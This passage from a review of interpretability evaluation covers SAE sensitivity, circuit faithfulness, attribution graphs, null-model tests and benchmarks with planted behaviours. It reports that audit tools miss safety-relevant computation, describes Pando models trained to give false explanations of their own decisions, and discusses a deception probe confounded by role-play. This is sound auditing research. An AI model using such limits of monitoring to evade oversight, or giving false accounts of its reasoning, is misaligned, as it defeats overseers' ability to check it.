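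Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, although larger dictionaries explain more variance. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of a million. Tian and colleagues calculated these averages after excluding features that appeared fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. This removed 51 per cent of features at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger one.

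In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the number of active features per token moved the two kinds of score in opposite directions. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and checked whether features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. In the largest dictionaries, it also reduced reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. Rare features often rank just above the TopK cutoff, where a small change of wording can displace them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out of 94.1 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest from it.

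Tian and colleagues had found a slight trend the other way, in which more active features tended to have higher sensitivity. They averaged over all the features that passed their filter, so the two results may not conflict. Huang and colleagues' "rare" features were active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, so neither study measures the very rare concepts that a dictionary is most likely to miss.

### Faithful and complete circuits

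Dictionary scores measure how much of the model's state survives the reconstruction. The next question is how much of the work behind a particular output an explanation captures. For circuits, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a test that needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and an output measure m, such as the difference between two logits. Faithfulness is commonly written as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

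M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full effect.

A circuit can reach that score and still leave out redundant components, as a circuit containing only A does when the output is "A or B". *Completeness* tests for this by removing the same components K from the circuit and from the model:

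m(C without K) ≈ m(M without K), for every K inside C

Removing A turns off the circuit's output, but the model's output stays on because of B, so the circuit is incomplete. Testing every subset of a circuit is rarely practical. A circuit of 26 attention heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check only a sample.

### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs aim to cover a model's computation without starting from a chosen behaviour or a list of components. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds them:

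1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones.
2. They substitute these features for the model's MLPs, which gives a *replacement model*.
3. For one prompt, they add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run.
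4. They calculate the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is a_s · w_st, the activation of s times the combined weight of all the paths from s to t. These edges add up to the input of t.
5. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Low reconstruction error does little to guarantee that a replacement model reproduces the original model's computation. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Yet when they ran the replacement model without error nodes, its top token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of test prompts, because small errors at each layer compounded. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, which made it more demanding.

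Once Ameisen and colleagues add the error nodes and fix the attention patterns, the outputs match the original model's exactly. The error nodes fill whatever gap remains, so this match is not evidence that the graph is right. The graph also does not explain where an error node's contribution came from. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active, but the researchers could not trace what had activated those features.

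### The two graph scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge and rescale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled sizes of its edges.

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by averaging the explained share of each node's input, with more weight on influential nodes. Unlike circuit completeness, it involves no ablation.

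Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and the feature gets 60 per cent of its input from tokens and 40 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6)/1.8 = 0.71. The gap between the scores grows with the length of the path, because each step multiplies the replacement score by another fraction.

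Path length also explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. For one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. In another example, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

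The cross-layer version scores higher, but its shorter paths may be less faithful to the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another across layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which removed this interaction from the graph even though the original model may work that way.

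Pruning reduces coverage further. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce completeness by around 20 per cent. The score of one graph for an acronym fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55. Researchers outside Anthropic use the same scores. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two circuits about capital cities.

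The scores count a feature as explained even when its label is wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature as marking sums that end in 5. They then plotted its activity over every pair of two-digit numbers and found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The label of a feature about refusal can't be checked this way, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

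### Predicting the effect of a change

If a graph captures the model's mechanism, it should predict what happens when a researcher changes a feature. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph.

They also made the same change in the original model and in the version with error nodes, keeping attention fixed in both. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Many layers later, the directions agreed less and the sizes could be badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though their reconstructions were better.

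These results support short paths through a graph more than long ones. Even for short paths, some of the agreement between graph and experiment is almost automatic, because with attention fixed, the weights that produced an edge also determine one feature's direct effect on the next. The informative test is whether a change to feature A that affects feature B goes on to affect feature C. In the case studies, the researchers usually confirmed such effects for groups of features, but they tried intervening at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, which suggests that the features they had identified were only part of the mechanism.

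### Adding attention patterns

The original graphs show what information attention heads move but not why the heads attend to a particular token. This omission lowers neither score, because a fixed attention pattern produces no error node. A graph can therefore score well even if it omits the most important step.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier word "Sally", but leaves out how the model selected that word from the others. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B among the options, but leaves out how the model identified B as the correct option.

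Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months later. An attention head scores a pair of positions by combining the vector q at the position doing the attending with the vector k at the position it may attend to:

score = qᵀWk

W is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. If q is a sum of features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and k is a sum of features gⱼ with activations bⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs,

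Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀWgⱼ)

plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from what these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and offered generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attended to the option where "correct answer" features were active. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice.

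The method explains each score separately, but a head's attention depends on how the scores at all positions compare. To learn why a head ignored a position, a researcher still has to inspect the scores by hand. The new graphs also use SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, to make it easier to work out which heads carried each edge. As a result, the steps through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues therefore explain more of the attention computation but explain the MLPs less well.

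### How many prompts the graphs explain

An attribution graph covers one output token on one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the original method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that this share is hard to measure precisely, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They selected their published examples from that quarter.

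An explanation of one prompt may also fail to transfer to other prompts with the same output. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

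The graphs show only active features by default, so they can miss mechanisms that work by keeping a feature switched off. For example, when Haiku recognises a famous name, features for that name suppress other features that would lead it to say it can't answer. Researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An auditor who did not know which prompts to compare could easily overlook the suppression.

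For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation. If an audit found no problems, they would treat that as only modest evidence that the model is safe.

### Coverage@K

Measuring coverage of behaviours requires a defined set of cases and a rule for when an explanation applies. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) supply both for image classifiers. They define a behaviour as a set of images that the model treats alike, such as all the deer it labels correctly or all the lakes it mistakes for pasture. An explanation is either a smallest set of concepts that preserves the model's answer when every other concept is erased from its activations, or a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer.

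*Maximum Coverage@K* is the largest number of images that any K explanations account for together. Take ten correctly labelled deer and three explanations:

| Explanation | Images it accounts for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Antlers | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
| Grass | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |

With K = 1, the best choice is "forest", which covers 6 of the 10 images. With K = 2, the best pair is "forest" and "grass", which covers 9 because no image falls under both. "Forest" and "antlers" cover only 8. A third explanation adds nothing, and image 10 remains unexplained. Checking every combination of thousands of candidates would take too long, so Canizales and colleagues repeatedly pick the explanation that adds the most new images.

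For each of the four behaviours examined most closely, at least one way of erasing concepts needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image, and the next-best way needed no more than ten. These results are less impressive than they look, because the set of images includes only those for which the method could find at least the trivial explanation that lists every concept in the vocabulary. Images that the method could not handle at all therefore do not lower the score.

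The search also found hundreds or thousands of explanations for some images, which makes it easier for a few popular ones to cover the whole set. When Canizales and colleagues mixed images from several behaviours, each explanation's coverage fell, so the popular explanations do not apply to everything. But they can still look wrong to a person. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations with the widest coverage for satellite images of annual crops. Such an explanation might reveal a spurious cue in the classifier, or an error in the step that translates its activations into concepts.

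Canizales and colleagues leave language models to future work. They expect that explanations would need to include the order of events, since a language model's behaviour happens over a sequence of tokens. The nearest figure for attribution graphs is Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that the graphs satisfied the researchers on a quarter of prompts. Each prompt had its own graph, whereas Coverage@K counts the cases that a few shared explanations account for under a fixed rule. A developer could apply such a rule to a chosen set of prompts, but the resulting percentage would not apply to behaviours that those prompts never elicit.

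## Running a method where there is nothing to find

A high accuracy or coverage score means little unless we know what the same method would score on a network that has learned nothing. The 2009 salmon study made this kind of comparison by using a dead fish as a null model, meaning a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The fish couldn't respond to photographs of people, so the "active" regions had to come from the analysis.

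Null models are much easier to build for neural networks than for brains, because a researcher can replace a network's weights with random numbers and rerun the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with BERT. It fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised copy, averaged the activations over each sentence, and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's verdict. Some did, with p-values below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, so 200 tests at that threshold would produce about ten false positives. A standard correction for multiple tests removes them.

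A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the verdict better than guessing. This result is less likely to be due to chance, because "wonderful" and "awful" have different starting vectors even in a random network, and random layers don't erase the difference.

### Ranking the real result among null runs

The paper turns the comparison into a test. A researcher applies the method to the real network and to B randomised ones, and calculates

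p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the B random ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 null runs it is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null run matches the real score, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 runs, the minimum is 0.0099.

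Twenty null runs are enough to test one claim, but testing several claims takes more. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies a common correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12, needs a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 null runs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null runs each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the verdict of film reviews far better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
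- **Part of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline of always giving the most common answer.
- **Location.** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the null runs kept the trained embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

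Much of the location information was in the embeddings before any layer had run, so doing better than guessing is not strong evidence that the model computes a map internally. However, a layer that does no better than a random network may still contain the information being tested for. A lot of part-of-speech information is available from the words themselves and survives random layers, so the test measures how much training adds to that. The sentiment probes also used only 1,000 sentences, and a larger sample might reveal a difference.

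### Saliency maps

Tests of this kind became well known through image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained classifier's weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared saliency maps (images of each pixel's attribution score) from before and after. Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no classifier.

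With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a bird's outline remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the input image appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and these methods still produced maps that an analyst could mistake for real explanations.

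*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later challenged the test, arguing that a method can fail it because of the task. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and the method may highlight it even for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the right map would differ from a random network's. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so its maps do depend on the model.

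*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a useless method can pass these checks. A method that outputs random noise gets an almost perfect score, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. A good method should keep some of its map when only the top layers are random, because those layers can't respond to anything the lower layers ignore, such as a patch of grass. Guided backpropagation also did substantially better than plain gradients at predicting which parts of an image would change the output when blurred.

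The test can therefore show that a method is insensitive to the weights on a given task, but it is a poor way to rank methods. Researchers still use it as a routine check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier.

### Random labels for probes

A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by keeping the network and replacing the labels. For part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They define

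selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent for real tags and 71.2 per cent for random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probe much more able to memorise. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

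Random labels and random weights can lead to different conclusions about the same layer. The table gives the linear probe's results in per cent.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On the real tags, probes on the second layer score only 0.3 points higher than probes on the untrained layers, but their selectivity is the highest of the three. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity and more on what the model has learned about grammar. However, 10.5 points of the 10.8-point selectivity advantage over the untrained layers come from doing worse on the random tags. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by losing information about which word it is processing.

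*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection to the control task, which assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps predict random labels. They contain word identity, which does help, so a probe's score on random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

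More recent work designs controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rate at that position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

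### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by making part of the dictionary random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. As a control, they replaced the token vectors in a trained model with new random noise each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

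A language model then described each sampled feature and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens in a text. In the largest model, these judgements were about as accurate for the randomised transformers as for the trained one, and close to chance for the noise control. The trained and random versions were easier to tell apart in the smallest model, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference.

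The features from random transformers may be real. Suppose an activation is a sparse mixture of features, a = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and only a few entries of z are active. A random matrix W turns it into Wa = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few entries active. Text has this kind of structure, since most words and topics are rare, and an SAE can recover it after it has passed through random layers. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random layers can make their inputs sparser. A random transformer's activations can therefore have structure even though the model has learned no computation, and a good description score can't distinguish that structure from learned computation.

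They did find a measure that separates the models. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A feature active only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. However, the noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy does not prove that features are abstract.

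### Circuits against random circuits

For circuits, the null can be another part of the same network. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits, at a significance level of 0.05. This meant beating at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit more faithful than exactly 90 per cent of all random circuits would beat 95 or more about 5.8 per cent of the time, which is above the 5 per cent limit.

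The circuits for the names and years tasks in GPT-2 passed even against random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large will usually miss some connection the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it includes all 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time. Beating random circuits shows that the chosen connections matter, but not that the circuit is complete or free of unnecessary parts.

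Shi and colleagues therefore added three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the one for repeating a sequence passed the last two tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the names and years circuits, failed every test, and about 20 per cent of the connections in the names circuit and about 50 per cent in the years circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test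 only means that the test found no significant difference, and the researchers did not measure how often it would miss a real one.

A badly matched null can even reverse a conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) repeated a circuit analysis with many defensible settings and counted how often two versions led to different claims. Pooled over all circuit sizes, pairs of discovered circuits led to different claims 73 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for random circuits of matching size. But a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component, so all such circuits support the same claim, which lowers the pooled random rate. With size held fixed, the rates were 27 per cent for discovered circuits and 42 per cent for random ones.

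### Choosing a null

Each null removes some things and preserves others, which determines what a researcher can learn from it.

| Null | What it preserves | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Does the result depend on training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The starting vectors as well | Do the layers add to what the embeddings contain? |
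| Randomly rotated activations | Lengths and angles | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Can the fitting procedure produce the result by itself? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Did the result depend on later training? |

A null can be useless for one method and informative for another. Rotating the activations, for example, can't expose a bad linear probe. If R is the rotation, w is the probe's direction and h is an activation vector, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so a probe with direction Rw makes exactly the same predictions from the rotated activations. The same rotation would be a useful test of a claim that one particular neuron represents a concept, because it generally mixes that neuron's activation with those of other neurons.

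Studies that change activations need their own nulls. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether moving activations along a fitted direction changes a model's answer, and compares the effect with those of two other directions. One is refitted on shuffled labels, which shows what the procedure produces without a real signal. The other is random but matches the spread of the activations, which shows whether any ordinary direction would have a similar effect.

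Small samples raise the null score. The measured correlation between two unrelated variables typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, or 0.1 for 100 examples. If 1,000 features are compared with a variable unrelated to any of them, the largest correlation across those 100 examples will typically exceed 0.3. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that encoders carrying no information scored above zero on standard measures for this reason, and that the ratio of features to examples determined how far above zero they scored. Interpretability studies often have more features than examples.

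*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tests 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data and calls its choice of null one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest test requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

Running a method on shuffled labels or rotated saved activations takes relatively little compute because the language model does not need retraining. Testing dictionaries this way takes more, because each run on a randomised model requires training another SAE.

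### Declaring the task

Before choosing a null, a researcher has to know what the explanation is supposed to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, and proposes that researchers declare three things: the questions and how much weight each gets (μ), the class of explanations they allow (ℰ), and the measure of error (D). The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

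L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

For a linear probe, a question is which label goes with an activation, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the share of wrong labels. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs on a prompt, the allowed explanations are subsets of the network's connections, and the error is the difference between the subset's output and the full network's.

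Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but the declaration lets readers see that choice. According to the paper, it is not meant for exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses.

Its main use is to show whether the questions are enough to identify a single explanation. In the earlier network, nodes A and B each copy the input X, and the output is "A or B". If the only question is what the network outputs for each X, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have an error of 0. Suppose we add four questions, which ask for the output when A is forced to 0, A is forced to 1, B is forced to 0 and B is forced to 1, and weight all five equally. If X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the circuit {B} is wrong half the time when A is forced to 1 and half the time when B is forced to 0, so its average error is (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2. By symmetry, {A} also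 scores 0.2, while {A, B} still scores 0. Adding questions can't increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, so removing questions can't make an explanation unique if it wasn't already.

### What a null cannot detect

A null model would not have revealed this ambiguity. Suppose a researcher asks only the first question and none of 100 randomised networks yields such a good fit. Circuits {A} and {B} both get a significant p-value of 0.0099, but they still imply different effects of interventions. The test compares each explanation only with chance, so it cannot distinguish between them. The same applies to causal tests with very flexible matching, where many incompatible algorithms can fit one network.

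Nulls also miss confounds that the network has learned. A deception probe that detects role-play instead of deception could outperform one trained on a random network, because training taught the model to represent role-play. It would also outperform a probe trained on shuffled labels, because shuffling breaks the link between role-play and the label. A probe that finds information the model has learned but doesn't use would pass both tests for similar reasons.

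Running a method where there is nothing to find can reveal only false positives. To measure how often the method misses something, researchers need a network known to contain what they are looking for.

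## Comparing methods on models with planted behaviours

A model organism has a planted behaviour, which gives researchers a known answer that a null model cannot provide. They give an investigator a method and count how often the investigator finds the behaviour. Repeating this with several methods on the same models lets researchers compare the methods, provided that two further conditions hold.

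A fair comparison needs an equal budget and a black-box baseline. The budget matters because an investigator who runs 100 prompts will usually learn more than one who runs ten, whatever tool each has. The black-box baseline is the success rate of an investigator who sees only the model's replies. If a model's replies readily reveal its hidden behaviour, an investigator will succeed with or without a sparse dictionary.

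### Hidden rules with true, false and missing explanations

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) is a benchmark built around these conditions. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields, for example whether to buy a car given its colour, year and horsepower. For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree using one to four of the fields and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of its decisions. A two-field tree might be "buy a red car if it dates from after 2015, and a blue one if it dates from before 2010". The researchers kept only models that followed their tree more than 95 per cent of the time.

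The 720 models form three groups of 240. One group learned to add a true reason to each decision. Another learned to give a false reason, citing fields that the rule ignores. The third learned only to answer yes or no.

The investigator received a model's decisions on ten random inputs and one tool's output on the same ten. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

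| Shown besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP (attribution with a modified backward pass) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features, selected by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
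| Attribution graphs | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model: vote among matching trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Reading a model's explanation of its own behaviour worked better than any tool when the explanation was true. When it was false or missing, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other tools gave no reliable benefit.

The last row gives a baseline for judging those gains. It shows the results of a simple program written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree. The program samples trees that fit the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. It doesn't use the model's internals, yet it averages 77.3 per cent over the three groups, compared with 77.1 for plain gradients and 79.3 for RelP. An auditor would not normally know what form a hidden rule takes, so the program is not a practical alternative. But its score shows that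 GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten decisions.

The benefit of gradients is clearer for identifying the fields in the rule. On F1, which combines fields correctly and wrongly named, RelP scored 78.4 per cent in the group without explanations, compared with 61.6 per cent when the investigator saw only the ten decisions. Much of this advantage disappears in prediction accuracy because the investigator also needs the cut-off values, such as the year 2015, which ten examples seldom determine. With four-field rules, every method predicted only 57 to 61 per cent of decisions correctly. RelP helped most when examples were scarcest, adding about 10 points when the investigator saw three decisions instead of ten.

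Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent search for a better method. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours and beat RelP by 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error. The improvements came from combining and presenting existing signals. More than 45 other attempts, including ones with SAE features and attention weights, produced no improvement.

### The elicitation confounder

Many earlier evaluations did not check whether prompting alone would have revealed the behaviour, so an apparent gain from a white-box tool might reflect better questioning rather than information from inside the model. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder* and prove a limit on what a tool can add.

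Let D be the decisions already observed, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information listed. Then

Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is conditional mutual information. It measures, in nats, how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives 0.69 nats of information when both answers are equally likely.

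The inequality follows from two steps. If the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" from p to q, the best guess becomes at most |q − p| more accurate. Pinsker's inequality limits |q − p| to the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over cases gives the formula.

With 0.02 nats of extra information, the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. A tool can come close to this limit. Suppose the transcript leaves a decision at 50:50 and the tool shifts it to 60:40 one way or the other. The tool has supplied 0.02 nats and raised the accuracy of the best guess from 50 to 60 per cent. If the model's explanation already states the rule, the extra information is zero, and no tool can improve on a predictor that makes full use of the explanation.

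Real investigators do not make full use of the information they have, so a tool can help them without adding any. For example, it could point GPT-5.1 to a field that GPT-5.1 had overlooked in the ten decisions. A gain over a black-box baseline is therefore good evidence that the tool provided internal information only if the baseline investigator reasoned well about the transcript.

### Readouts of the decision and of the input

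Zhong and colleagues then examined the tools' output directly, without an investigator. For 80 car-buying models, they converted each tool's output into an importance score for each of five fields. They split the variation in the scores into three parts, due to which field was scored, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it. Only the third part concerns the model's decision. If a tool scores "colour" above "brand" in every model, whatever the rule, its scores reflect the prompt's contents.

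| Tool | Which field (%) | Its value (%) | Whether the rule uses it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Plain gradients | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| SAE features, by activation | 10.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| SAE features, selected by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Gradients helped because they measure how the decision responds to each field, while the logit lens mostly reflects which fields the model is processing. For SAE features selected by gradient, none of the three factors explains more than 1 per cent of the variation.

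Two design choices may have disadvantaged the SAEs and transcoders. They came from a public collection that predates the fine-tuning, so they had no opportunity to learn features for the new rules. The researchers also had to compute field scores differently for each kind of output. For gradients, they summed values over a field's tokens, but for SAEs they relied on written feature descriptions that mentioned the field. A poor description would lower the score even if the feature responded to the rule.

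### Tasks that models learned by themselves

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on abilities that models learn in ordinary training: the names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, school science and facts about cities. Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks in most models, so MIB scores methods by intervening on the models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports MIB's main results alongside those of a later open competition.

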